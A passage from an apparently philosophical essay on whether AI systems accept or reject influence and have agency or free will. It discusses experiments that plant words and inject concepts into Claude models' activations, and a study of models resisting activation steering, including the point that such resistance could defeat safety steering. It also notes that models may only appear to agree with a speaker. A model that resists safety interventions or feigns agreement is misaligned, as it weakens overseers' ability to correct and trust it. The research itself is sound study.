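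Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also warn that a model that changes its answer may only appear to agree with the other speaker. They had no access to anything they could identify as the model's beliefs. A partial check would be whether the new answer guides the model's later work. A model that agrees a bridge is closed and then plans a route over it has not accepted the claim in the sense relevant here.

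### Words put in a model's mouth

Some systems let users write part of a chatbot's reply, which developers call prefilling. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used prefilling to test whether models from the AI company Anthropic could tell a planted word from one they had produced.

Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked it for the first word that came to mind. He then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, and asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called the word an accident. They could do this by rereading the sentence and inferring that "bread" was an unlikely response, or by comparing the word with what their earlier activations had been preparing them to say.

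To separate these explanations, Lindsey changed the earlier activations. He recorded a model's activations when someone asked it to talk about bread, then subtracted the average of its activations for other words. This left a list of numbers that represented the concept. He added the list to the activations at the sentence before the planted word. The text stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 now often said it had meant to say "bread" and made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind.

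Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and planted words, and included several controls. Adding the concept of a random word instead did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the matching concept after the planted word, when the model was reading the question about its intention. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure the insertion had not overwritten the text. The effect was strongest when Lindsey made the change slightly more than halfway through the model's layers. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most clearly, and many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

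The controls make it likely that the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state. The model was therefore discriminating between influences, since it treated a planted word differently depending on whether the word matched the output it had been preparing. But it was easy to deceive, because an experimenter who planted both the word and the matching concept could get the model to accept the word as its own.

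A model's statement that it meant to say something is weak evidence that it chose to say it. Lindsey produced such statements by adding numbers to a model's computation. Even an accurate statement would show only that the output matched an earlier internal state. It would not show whether the model could have been in a different state, which is the issue in the Consequence Argument.

### Detecting an inserted concept

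In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers might insert a thought into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to say that it did and identify the concept. It also had to report the insertion before writing the word for the concept, so that it couldn't work out the answer by reading its own output. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to notice anything.

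To test whether inserted concepts simply make a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey inserted the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no. Yes answers did not increase. Models trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, did no better than chance at the task. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning inserted thoughts, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

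Models can notice that something is odd more easily than they can identify it. Lindsey inserted random numbers that represented no known concept into a model at high strength, and the model reported an inserted thought in 9 of 100 trials. The words it reported followed no clear pattern, and he suspects that it made them up. A later paper, *Emergent introspection in AI is content-agnostic*, discusses this weakness and claims that detection does not depend on the inserted content. *Latent Introspection* (2026) supports the more basic finding that models can detect concepts inserted earlier. If detection is separate from identification, a model might detect interference without being able to evaluate it.

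An instruction can also affect a model's internal state without affecting what it writes. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated subject, such as aquariums. All the models' activations represented aquariums more strongly when the models were told to think about them. The representation was also slightly stronger than usual when they were told not to, much as people find it hard not to think of something when told not to. In Opus 4.1, this representation had faded by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on the sentence. Lindsey notes that every model controls its internal states in a trivial sense, since its weights determine them. The experiment shows more specifically that the states change in the direction instructed.

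### Correcting course while someone alters the activations

In Lindsey's experiments, the model mostly had to report interference. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied whether models sometimes overcome it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into components that often correspond to recognizable topics. While a model was answering a question, they strengthened a component unrelated to the question and kept it strong throughout the reply. The model usually drifted off the subject. Occasionally it stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and went back to the question even though the interference continued.

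Llama-3.3-70B made such explicit restarts at a rate of 3.8%, and smaller Llama and Gemma models made them less often. McKenzie and colleagues used two controls to separate the moment of detection from the resistance that followed. They found that the relevant words a model had just written, which stay in its context and could keep it on the subject, did not fully explain the resistance.

This fits the definition of rejection better than staying unaffected would. The interference changed what the model wrote, then the model detected a mismatch with the question and stopped following the interference. The standard it applied seems to have been relevance to the task. However, the same weights produced both the drift and the restart. Prompting models to monitor themselves made restarts more common, as did training them on artificial examples of self-correction. The designer can therefore adjust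 how often a model resists, just as the route planner's programmer can adjust its threshold.

According to McKenzie and colleagues, the model cannot distinguish harmful from helpful steering. An engineer who altered a model's activations to keep it from giving dangerous advice could meet the same resistance as someone who altered them to make it lie.

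## What makes a system an agent that decides

Anyone who says that Llama-3.3-70B noticed it had drifted from a question and returned to it is treating the model as having a goal. People routinely treat each other this way, and most treat dogs and chess programs this way too. Accepting and rejecting influence are things an agent does, so it matters whether a designed system can be an agent and what would show that it is one.

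### The thermostat problem

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of treating things the intentional stance. To apply it to a chess program, you work out what the program ought to believe about the position, assume it wants to win, and predict it will play the move that best serves that aim. You could instead take the physical stance and calculate what the currents in its circuits will do, or the design stance and assume it works as its programmers intended. The intentional stance is much quicker, and it works even if you have never seen the code.

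Dennett held that anything we can "usefully and voluminously" predict in this way is by definition an intentional system. This definition does not cover everything. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses his example of a falling stone. You could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but you would then have to explain why it wants to get there along a parabola, which Newton's laws already predict without any reference to wants.

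A thermostat is harder to exclude. "Start heating when the temperature falls below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple, and they predict the same behaviour. Dennett accepted the thermostat as the simplest artefact to which the intentional stance applies. On his account, it believes that the room is cold and decides to turn on the heating, and presumably the float valve in a toilet cistern decides to let in water. If deciding requires no more than this, a language model certainly decides, but saying so tells us very little about the model.

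The usefulness of attributing beliefs also seems to depend on who is predicting. Superhuman Martians who could calculate a chess program's next move from its electronics would not need to attribute beliefs to it. Dennett replied to a similar worry in "True Believers" (1981). He argued that Martians who predicted every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords would still miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. The intentional stance picks out what those movements have in common, and this pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

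### List's three conditions

List wants agency to be less dependent on interpretation than Dennett's definition makes it. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, just as owning a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, although the ability to drive does not consist in owning one. He then sets three conditions for free will:

1. Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
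2. Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A belief here is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of how they are to be. Critics doubt that language models have beliefs because a model may give different answers to different users. In reply, List uses Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that an accurate picture of the world helps a model predict text, which is all that training rewards. Such a picture helps a person plan a journey from Prague to Toronto in the same way. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode where places are and when things happened. This finding supports the claim that models represent the world, but a representation must also guide what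 the model does to serve as a belief.

The second condition rests on List's argument that alternatives exist at the level of agents even if the hardware is deterministic. He adds that explaining what agents do in terms of their goals presupposes alternatives. For example, a political scientist who explains why someone voted for one party assumes that the voter could have chosen another.

Causal control needs a more exact definition. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two things are true:

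1. Without that state, the agent would not have performed the action.
2. With that state, in other similar circumstances, the agent would also have performed it.

List gives the example of raising his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. Without that intention he would have kept his arm down, and with it he would have raised his arm even if the room had been a little warmer. The exact pattern of firing in his brain does not meet the first requirement, because if a few neurons had fired differently, he would still have intended to vote yes and raised his arm.

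The route planner shows the same contrast with numbers. When the highway authority reports that the bridge is closed, the planner's probability of closure rises to 0.96 and it sends drivers another way. The difference-maker is that the probability is above 0.9, since otherwise the planner would have sent drivers over the bridge. The exact value is not, because the planner would have done the same at 0.95. The planner has adopted the claim when its probability is above 0.9, so its adoption of the claim explains the detour, rather than some finer detail of its memory.

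But a thermostat passes this test too, because a reading below 19.5 degrees makes the difference to whether the heating comes on. To exclude it, List adds that we should ascribe free will only where treating a system as a chooser explains its behavior clearly better than not doing so. He thinks a thermostat and a chess computer both fail this condition, since each is just as easy to explain as a mechanism that goes from one state to the next.

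List's verdict on the thermostat seems easier to defend than his verdict on the chess computer. You can write down a thermostat's whole rule in a sentence, but nobody could write out every chess position with the move that follows it. In practice you would describe the chess computer's rule as "play the move with the highest score", which already mentions options and a ranking of them. List concedes in a footnote that someone who needs the program's objective function to state the rule may not have got rid of choice at all.

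List also says that if an AI system is so complex that we cannot in practice explain it without attributing goals to it, it is in the same position as a human being. Whether such an explanation is feasible depends partly on who is explaining the system. If engineers learned to explain a model's answers from its circuits, his evidence that it makes choices would become weaker, even though the model had not changed. List can accept this, because evidence can change while the facts stay the same. But he would still need to explain what the underlying fact is, apart from our difficulty in replacing the goal-based explanation.

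### Voyager and an imagined drone

In 2025, Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher in Finland, applied the three conditions to two agents that run on language models, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. One is Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft. A language model proposes Voyager's next task and writes code to carry it out, and Voyager saves working code to reuse later. The other is Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft.

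Martela concludes that both meet all three conditions. The news site The Debrief quotes him as calling an explanation in terms of goals, alternatives and intentions the "best (and only viable)" one for their behaviour. He thinks the same is true of currently available agents of this kind. He calls what they have "functional free will", a phrase List avoids because it may suggest something less than real free will.

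Voyager is the better of the two cases because anyone can run it and test the claim. Its current task is stored as text, so a researcher could replace "mine iron" with "build a shelter", change nothing else, and see whether Voyager behaves differently. The researcher could then keep the task and change the landscape. These tests correspond to the two requirements for a difference-making cause. If Voyager passed both, its goal would explain its behaviour, but calling this the "only viable" explanation would still be too strong. If Voyager kept walking into the same wall, for example, a programmer would probably look for the explanation in its code.

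Nobody can test Spitenik, because its author decides what it does. An author who describes a drone as hunting for targets and changing its plans has already taken the intentional stance, so the stance is bound to explain the drone well. A real drone with the same reputation might turn out to follow a short list of triggers. Imagined cases can show what a definition implies, as Frankfurt's story about Black and Jones does for the idea that responsibility requires alternatives. They can't show that existing machines meet a condition that depends on which explanation works best.

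### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defined an agent without referring to beliefs or desires. They called a system an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A system is interactive if it and its environment act on each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without directly responding to something outside it, and adaptable if interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

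The route planner is interactive, because reports change its figures and its routes change the traffic. It would be autonomous if it gradually lowered the probability of a closure as hours passed without further reports. It isn't adaptable, because its likelihood ratios stay as the programmer set them. It would be adaptable if it compared each report with what drivers later found at the bridge and revised the ratio for that source.

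Even then, the verdict would depend on how closely you looked. Someone who watched only the routes would say the planner had changed its rule for handling the source, while someone who read the code would see one unchanging rule that updates a table. Floridi and Sanders accept this consequence, and List quotes their remark that being an agent depends on the level of analysis. A language model in use raises the same difficulty. Its weights are frozen, but if a user tells it to distrust every message without a date, it may handle later messages differently. Whether the model has adapted depends on whether you count the earlier conversation as part of its rule or its input.

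Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that Floridi and Sanders start from much too broad an idea of an agent. They begin with anything that initiates a change in its environment, and they acknowledge that this definition does not distinguish a human being from an earthquake. Van Lier would reserve the word "agent" for things that can have something "up to" them. Floridi and Sanders's three criteria do narrow the definition, excluding earthquakes because they do not learn, but none of them requires appraisal. A planner that raised its trust in whichever source sent the most reports would count as adaptable even though it would judge bridges poorly.

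### Agent or device: a comparison of two models

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. You watch what a system does and ask how probable its behaviour would have been if it were pursuing a goal, and how probable it would have been if it were simply reacting to its surroundings. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Here G is the probability that the agent models assigned to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device models assigned to it.

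They tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. In their test, a device has a table that gives its next move based on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. These have 24 combinations, each with four possible moves, so about 280 trillion such tables are possible. An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and takes the shortest way there, apart from occasional mistakes. G and D are averages over all the agents and all the devices. The results table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so the model with the lower value explains the path better.

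| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
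| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

For the magenta balloon, the difference in cost is 6.85, which makes the path about 940 times as probable under the agent models. Neither kind of model explains the random path well, and the triangle has a 0.92 probability of being a device. Orseau and colleagues handled the path with two destinations by using a model that lets an agent switch goals occasionally. Without such switches, the agent's cost would have been 92.1 and the system would have been classified as a device. A system can therefore switch goals and still count as an agent, as long as it doesn't do so at every step.

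The answer depends on which goals the observer considers. Someone might say that the triangle that follows walls wants to avoid bumping into them, but that goal was not among the four. The answer also depends on how the observer measures simplicity. A single program can contain the instruction "find the best action for this goal and take it", so if the measure ignores computing time, describing any agent as a device adds at most a fixed amount of complexity. Orseau and colleagues consider a measure that penalizes computing time, which largely removes this effect. On that view, part of the reason to call something an agent is that working out its behaviour any other way would take too long.

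A system that follows a fixed rule can still count as an agent. One example is the network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. Describing it as an agent takes only a short phrase, "it wants to win at Go", while a description of it as a device would consist mainly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

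The test is based only on behaviour. The experimenters chose the triangle's paths, so nothing inside it wanted the magenta balloon or consulted a table when it headed there. McCarthy's definition separates two route planners, one that uses a fixed threshold of 0.9 and one that compares the expected delays. They make the same choice at every probability, so they would get the same score, although only the second compares two courses of action.

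### What happens when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would not have grown if the pipe had been wider. The paper uses this example to argue against identifying agents by comparing models, a method that considers only what a system actually does and so might mistake the rock for something that aims to stop the water.

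In their main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p, and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q. A mouse that chooses right therefore finds the cheese with this probability:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

They start with p at 0.75 and q at 0.9, and then ask what the mouse would do if each were different.

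| Chance of ending up where it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Finds cheese if it chooses right | Finds cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

A mouse that knows about these changes, perhaps from many tries under each arrangement, will switch sides in the second and third rows, while a toy mouse that always rolls to the right will not. The test can also show what the mouse wants. If cheese is equally likely wherever the mouse ends up, a mouse that only wants cheese will ignore how slippery the ice is, but changes in the ice will still affect the choice of a mouse that likes the right-hand square for its own sake.

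Suppose that engineers train a program in the mouse's place by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more probable. The program learns to go right under the first arrangement, and the engineers then freeze it. If someone moves the cheese, as in the second row, the frozen program still goes right, and its success rate drops from 70% to 30%. If the engineers retrain it under the new arrangement, it learns to go left. By this definition, the training process is an agent but the frozen program is not.

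Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder. Designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This supports the sceptic about simple devices, since only the designers would have responded to the change.

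They say only that a trained policy "in general" won't be an agent, so a system with a fixed rule may still be one. Suppose that roadworks raise the delay from turning back at a closed bridge from 20 minutes to 60, and someone enters the new figure in both route planners. If the probability that the bridge is closed is 0.69, driving to it now means an average delay of 41.4 minutes, so the planner that compares delays sends drivers on the 18-minute detour. The planner with the threshold still sends them to the bridge, because its threshold of 0.9 doesn't depend on the length of the delay. Both planners follow fixed rules, and nobody has changed their code, but only the one that compares delays takes the effects of its actions into account.

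A language model might be like either planner, and we can't tell which from the fact that its weights are frozen. You could test this by telling it in the middle of a game that two buttons have swapped functions and seeing whether it swaps the buttons it presses. You could test a person the same way, and Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because you can explain the change to them in words. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because a model that pressed the wrong button might have a goal but be bad at pursuing it. The proof that their method finds the right agents doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that every agent always chooses the best action.

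The method can also find more than one agent in a single machine. In a common kind of training, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. The actor adapts when the effect of following the predictions changes, and the critic adapts when the rewards change, so Kenton and colleagues count two agents with different aims. In a less detailed description, the same system appears as one agent that seeks reward. List attributes free will to the whole system that makes the choice rather than to the computer it runs on, much as a person, rather than a brain, makes choices.

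### Prompts and supervision

A self-driving car does nothing until someone gives it a destination, and a chatbot usually writes nothing until someone prompts it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that we should not think of such machines as acting on their own, because humans initiate and supervise what the machines do and can take over. He accepts that the machines have a significant kind of agency, but he calls it collaborative. The human partner has authority over the machine and makes the most important decisions, such as what to aim at and when to stop.

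Van Lier extends this to language models. To get a meaningful text, a user has to find the right prompt, check the result and know what to correct. The model and the user produce the text together, and the user supplies the understanding. Van Lier is less certain about self-driving laboratories, where an AI system forms hypotheses, designs experiments and runs them on a robotic platform. Such a laboratory is autonomous compared with earlier machines, but compared with a scientist it may only be automating a routine on a larger scale, because the robot and a largely predetermined procedure limit what it can try.

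List replies that a system can make choices while it is active even if somebody has to activate it. A hibernating animal is still an agent while its agency is dormant. He also imagines a drone that patrols a coast for months and responds to threats nobody defined beforehand, and he thinks such a system would take initiatives.

Initiation seems to be the weaker part of the objection. A judge hears only the cases that other people bring to her, and she still decides them. Supervision matters more. If a dispatcher approves every route before the drivers see it, the planner is an adviser, and for the drivers' purposes the dispatcher accepts or rejects the report of a closed bridge. Without the dispatcher, the same planner's routes go straight to the drivers. How far Nyholm's description fits therefore depends on how people use a machine as well as on what the machine is. The planner appraises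 the report in the same way in both arrangements, so his argument bears more on who has the final say than on whether the machine accepts anything.

### Systems that maintain themselves

A bacterium takes in sugar and uses it to rebuild the membrane and the chemical machinery that let it take in sugar. If there is more sugar on one side, it swims that way. Some philosophers of mind think that agency starts here, with a living thing that keeps itself going. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, use theories of this kind to argue that language models are not autonomous agents. They set three conditions:

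1. Individuality: an agent is the product of its own activity.
2. Normativity: it generates its own norms or goals.
3. Interactional asymmetry: it is the origin and the sustained source of its dealings with its environment.

In their view, a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. Engineers and training produce it, and nothing it writes directly affects it. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", a library that talks. It can take part in tasks structured around a purpose, but it has no purpose of its own. They also criticise people who dismiss language models as mere statistical machines.

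Their view has an advantage over the other tests because it explains why something is good or bad for a system without relying on an observer's judgment. Sugar is good for the bacterium because without it the bacterium falls apart. A temperature of 20 degrees is good for the people in the house, but the thermostat would be no worse off at 5. Similarly, a language model that accepts a false correction makes a mistake by its users' standards but loses nothing itself.

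A model's earlier replies do affect its later ones, because they stay in its context. Gemma, for example, held on to its earlier answers when its context showed that it had given them. But these effects last only as long as the conversation and don't change the weights, so they are far from self-maintenance.

Suppose, though, that the route planner had to pay for its own server out of drivers' fees, and would shut down if too many drivers left. Its mistakes would then threaten its existence. But when the highway authority reported a closure, it would still do the same sum and arrive at 0.96. Its appraisal would be unchanged, so it is hard to see why it should accept the report now if it did not before. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that paying for a server is too unlike being alive, because other people would still build and repair the planner. They could also say that a claim means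 something only to a system with something at stake. The second answer would make their view directly relevant to acceptance, but they would need to show that a system with nothing at stake cannot appraise a claim.

### Consciousness and ultimate goals

The route planner can find many ways to save drivers time, but it can't consider whether saving ten minutes is worth sending lorries through a quiet village, because it was built only to save time. A human dispatcher can consider this and may change her mind about what the job is for. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* makes this difference central to its criticism of List.

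They argue that List's three conditions capture only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly without human intervention. What they call strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of values. To do that, a system has to care about values, and they hold that caring requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt, pride and regret. They believe no current AI system has these, so none has strong free will. They worry that List's looser use of the term would help developers avoid blame by saying the system decided.

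As part of their evidence, they cite survey experiments in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they took the robots to be conscious, and in which emotions such as guilt and pride accounted for the link between the two. These experiments show how people use the words, but people may be wrong about what free will requires. They are also wrong to accuse List of treating descriptions in terms of goals as convenient summaries with no causal force, because his third condition requires that a system's goals and beliefs make a difference to what it does.

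List disagrees with them outright about consciousness. In his view, others can establish from outside whether a system has free will, whereas consciousness is a matter of what things are like for the subject. He thinks each could exist without the other. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, would have goals, options and control, while a passive "experience machine" would have feelings but do nothing. He admits that some philosophers think agency itself requires consciousness, and that Dennett did not accept that zombies make sense.

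The driver who brakes before she knows what alarmed her partly supports his view. His critics can answer that she is a conscious being who learned to drive by paying attention, and that her quick responses get their meaning from the rest of her life. The example shows that acceptance doesn't need consciousness on every occasion, but it leaves open whether something that was never conscious could accept a claim.

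The demand for revisable goals has more force for accepting requests than for accepting factual claims. A mother who has never questioned that her child's health matters still accepts the doctor's diagnosis, and being able to stop caring about the child would not help her judge it. But someone who is asked to do something cruel may have to reconsider her goals, which a system that can only look for better ways to reach a given goal cannot do.

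A person who revises an ultimate goal still has to judge it by some standard. If she gives up ambition because she has come to value her friends more, she could also question the value she places on friendship, and would need a standard for that too. Nobody can carry out all these revisions, so at some point she relies on a value she has not chosen in this way. The planner relies on such a value from the start, namely the goal its programmer typed in, while she does so after some reflection, with values that come partly from her upbringing.

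## Whether a standard given by a designer can be the system's own

A sceptic can say that the route planner only carries out its programmer's verdicts, because the programmer gave it the standard it applies. People get many of their standards from their parents, but parents rarely plan what their child will decide, so they are a poor test of this claim. Philosophers have instead imagined people whose makers planned everything. They devised most of these design cases to find out whether determinism rules out free will and moral responsibility, and later writers applied them to machines.

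### The zygote argument

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the American philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess called Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its entire present state. She works out which zygote, or fertilised egg, would grow into someone who brings the event about, and assembles it inside a woman called Mary. Thirty years later, Mary's son Ernie thinks carefully about what to do, judges that a certain action is best and performs it, and the event follows. Ernie is mentally healthy and well informed, has excellent self-control, and meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for acting freely. The argument runs:

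1. Because of the way his zygote came about in his deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came about and the way any normal human zygote comes about in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

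Ernie might still seem responsible for his other actions, so Mele lets Diana plan those too. To support the second premise, he describes another deterministic universe in which exactly the same zygote forms in the usual way and Ernie lives exactly the same life. Neither Ernie had any say in what produced his zygote, the rest of the universe at that time, or the laws of nature, so it is hard to see why only one of them should be free. Mele is undecided about the first premise, so he does not accept the conclusion.

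Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, asks what would make Ernie unfree. If determinism alone does, the first premise assumes what the argument is meant to prove. If Diana's planning is part of the reason, Ernie differs from ordinary people, whose lives nobody planned, and the second premise is false. Kearns also imagines an indeterministic version in which Ernie has a small chance of becoming incapacitated every few seconds but never does, and everything goes as Diana planned. Someone who thinks the planning makes this Ernie unfree does not yet have a reason to think that people whose lives nobody planned are unfree.

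Machines have designers as well as deterministic rules, so a compatibilist who shows that determinism doesn't prevent a system from accepting or rejecting influence still has to show that design doesn't prevent it either.

### Pereboom's four cases

In *Living without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom, another American philosopher, starts with an obvious case of manipulation and removes the manipulation in stages. In all four cases, a man called Plum decides for selfish reasons to kill someone called White. Plum can generally use moral reasons to control his behaviour, and no irresistible desire drives him, but in these circumstances his way of reasoning makes the decision inevitable.

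| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists manipulate his brain when he is an adult |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life |
| 3 | His family and community trained him rigorously as a child |
| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world |

Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case, and that none of the later changes could make him responsible. For example, it seems irrelevant whether the neuroscientists do their work a few seconds or forty years before the murder. In every case, causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision, and Pereboom thinks this best explains why he isn't responsible. According to Kearns, Mele challenges that explanation with versions of the case in which the manipulation does not determine what Plum does, yet he still seems unfree.

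Michael McKenna took the cases in reverse order in "A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument" (2008). In the fourth case, Plum is like any other murderer in a deterministic world, and someone who has not already rejected compatibilism has no reason to be sure that he isn't responsible. If the differences between the cases don't matter, we can't be sure that he isn't responsible in the first case either. Philosophers call this a hard-line reply because McKenna accepts that a manipulated person may be free. Those who give a soft-line reply look for a relevant difference between manipulated people and everyone else.

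Fischer makes a similar argument about Ernie in *The Zygote Argument remixed*. John and Mary use contraception, Mary gets pregnant anyway, and thirty years later their son Ernie performs some action after normal deliberation. His parents' efforts to avoid having him don't affect whether he is responsible for it. Nor would it matter if they had wanted a baby, or had even timed the conception in the belief that it would lead him to perform this action. Fischer sees no reason why Diana's intentions should make a difference if the parents' intentions don't.

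In another of Fischer's examples, a random-number generator at a fertility clinic determines whether a robot implants a zygote in Mary. The robot has no plans for the child. Fischer thinks the resulting person can be responsible for what he does, and would be no less responsible if Diana had slipped into the clinic and implanted the same zygote herself.

People who start with Diana may conclude that ordinary determined people are unfree, while people who start with John and Mary may conclude that Ernie is free. Fischer sees no independent reason to prefer either starting point. He calls the result a stalemate and does not claim to have proved that Ernie is free.

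### Differences between Ernie and everyone else

Mele saw no way to reject the second premise, but Schlosser does reject it. Diana can't control thirty years of Ernie's life by making the right zygote, because what he does also depends on what happens to him. She also has to put the zygote into surroundings that will interact with it exactly as she intends at every step. In an ordinary deterministic world, nobody has fitted people to their circumstances in this way.

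Schlosser accepts that if Diana sets up a situation in which an adult, Eduard, makes and breaks a promise, Eduard seems as responsible as he would be if the situation had come about by chance, since it only brings out the character he already has. Schlosser thinks the case would be different if Diana had also arranged all the experiences that formed Eduard's character in childhood and changed it later.

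A chatbot's makers have less control than Diana, because users supply most of the situations in which it has to respond.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed another difference in 2017, which Gudmunsen (2023) discusses in detail in *Artificial Moral Agency*. They look for the causal source of an action, the factor most reliably connected with it across a range of circumstances. When you travel home, the source is normally your decision to go. You would have stayed if you had decided to stay, and many small changes in the circumstances would not have stopped you from going. Diana's plan is even more reliably connected with what Ernie does than his own decision is. If she had foreseen different circumstances for him, she could have built a different zygote to get the same result. The source of Ernie's action is therefore her intention, while the source of an ordinary person's action is usually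 their own decision, even if both actions are determined.

For the route planner, the result of this test depends on what we want to explain. The programmer's intentions explain well why the planner avoids closed bridges in general. If the roads had been different, he would have chosen different figures for the same purpose, much as the designer of a golf ball for the moon, in Gudmunsen's example, would use a heavier material to allow for the weaker gravity. But the programmer had no plans for this bridge on this morning. If the highway authority had reported it open, the planner would have sent drivers over it, and the programmer would not have changed the code to stop that. The planner's response to this report is most closely connected with the probability it calculates. Gudmunsen concludes that designers are the causal source of most of what existing artificial systems do, but this is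 more convincing for a system's general tendencies than for its individual verdicts.

The test also has to be revised for human cases. Hannah Tierney and David Glick describe a distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might be the causal source of the crash by Deery and Nahmias's measure, but the driver is still responsible. Gudmunsen's solution is to count only other agents, so that you lack autonomy in doing something if another agent's action is its causal source. Evolution gave people a craving for sugar and salt, but on this view the craving doesn't threaten their autonomy, because evolution isn't an agent. Gudmunsen suggests that engineers might create autonomous machines by letting them evolve.

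An earlier example of Mele's shows a problem with this solution. Beth is a philosopher who values many things more than philosophy. Her dean wants her to be like her colleague Ann, who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. After failing to persuade Beth, he hires brainwashers to replace her values with Ann's. Beth now loves the long hours and approves of her new life, however carefully she reflects on it. Ann still seems autonomous and Beth does not, although their minds now work in the same way. Gudmunsen accepts that Beth would be autonomous if an electrical field had changed her in exactly the same way, without anyone planning it. But she would have lost the same values just as suddenly, and it is hard to see why the dean's absence would make the new ones her own.

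### An android under remote control

The American philosopher Susan Wolf imagined an android that seems exactly like a human. A programmer determines all its actions, choices and thoughts, and can program its responses from day to day or even moment to moment. Wolf argues that it would be a mistake to feel gratitude or resentment towards the android, because it is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of its programmer.

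Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's course notes on the example, *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, object that this programmer is really an operator. A programmer in the usual sense writes the instructions and then leaves the machine alone. To choose the android's responses as events unfold, this one would need to receive whatever the android's cameras and microphones pick up, like someone remotely steering a robot on the ocean floor. Resenting the android's behaviour would then make sense, because the behaviour would be the operator's.

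The difference affects who accepts the claim. If you tell Wolf's android that a bridge is closed, the operator appraises the claim and the android only passes on his verdict. The route planner's programmer decided in advance how the planner would treat reports like the highway authority's, but he can't have appraised a report he has never seen.

The course notes still conclude that a machine's agency always derives from its designer, even if the machine learns or does things the designer didn't expect. They describe Ted, a paranoid survivalist who rigs up a gun to shoot anyone who opens his door. In another version, he builds an armed robot that compares faces with a database of friends. The robot adds people to the database when it observes Ted talking normally with them at the door, so the regular postman is safe, but when he falls ill, the robot kills his substitute. According to the notes,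 Ted should be sent to a secure psychiatric hospital and the robot should be scrapped.

They seem right about who is to blame. But the comparison of the substitute's face with the database took place in the robot, and Ted may never have known that the man existed. Ted can be to blame for building a machine that classifies strangers as enemies even if he didn't classify this one himself.

### Engineering as manipulation

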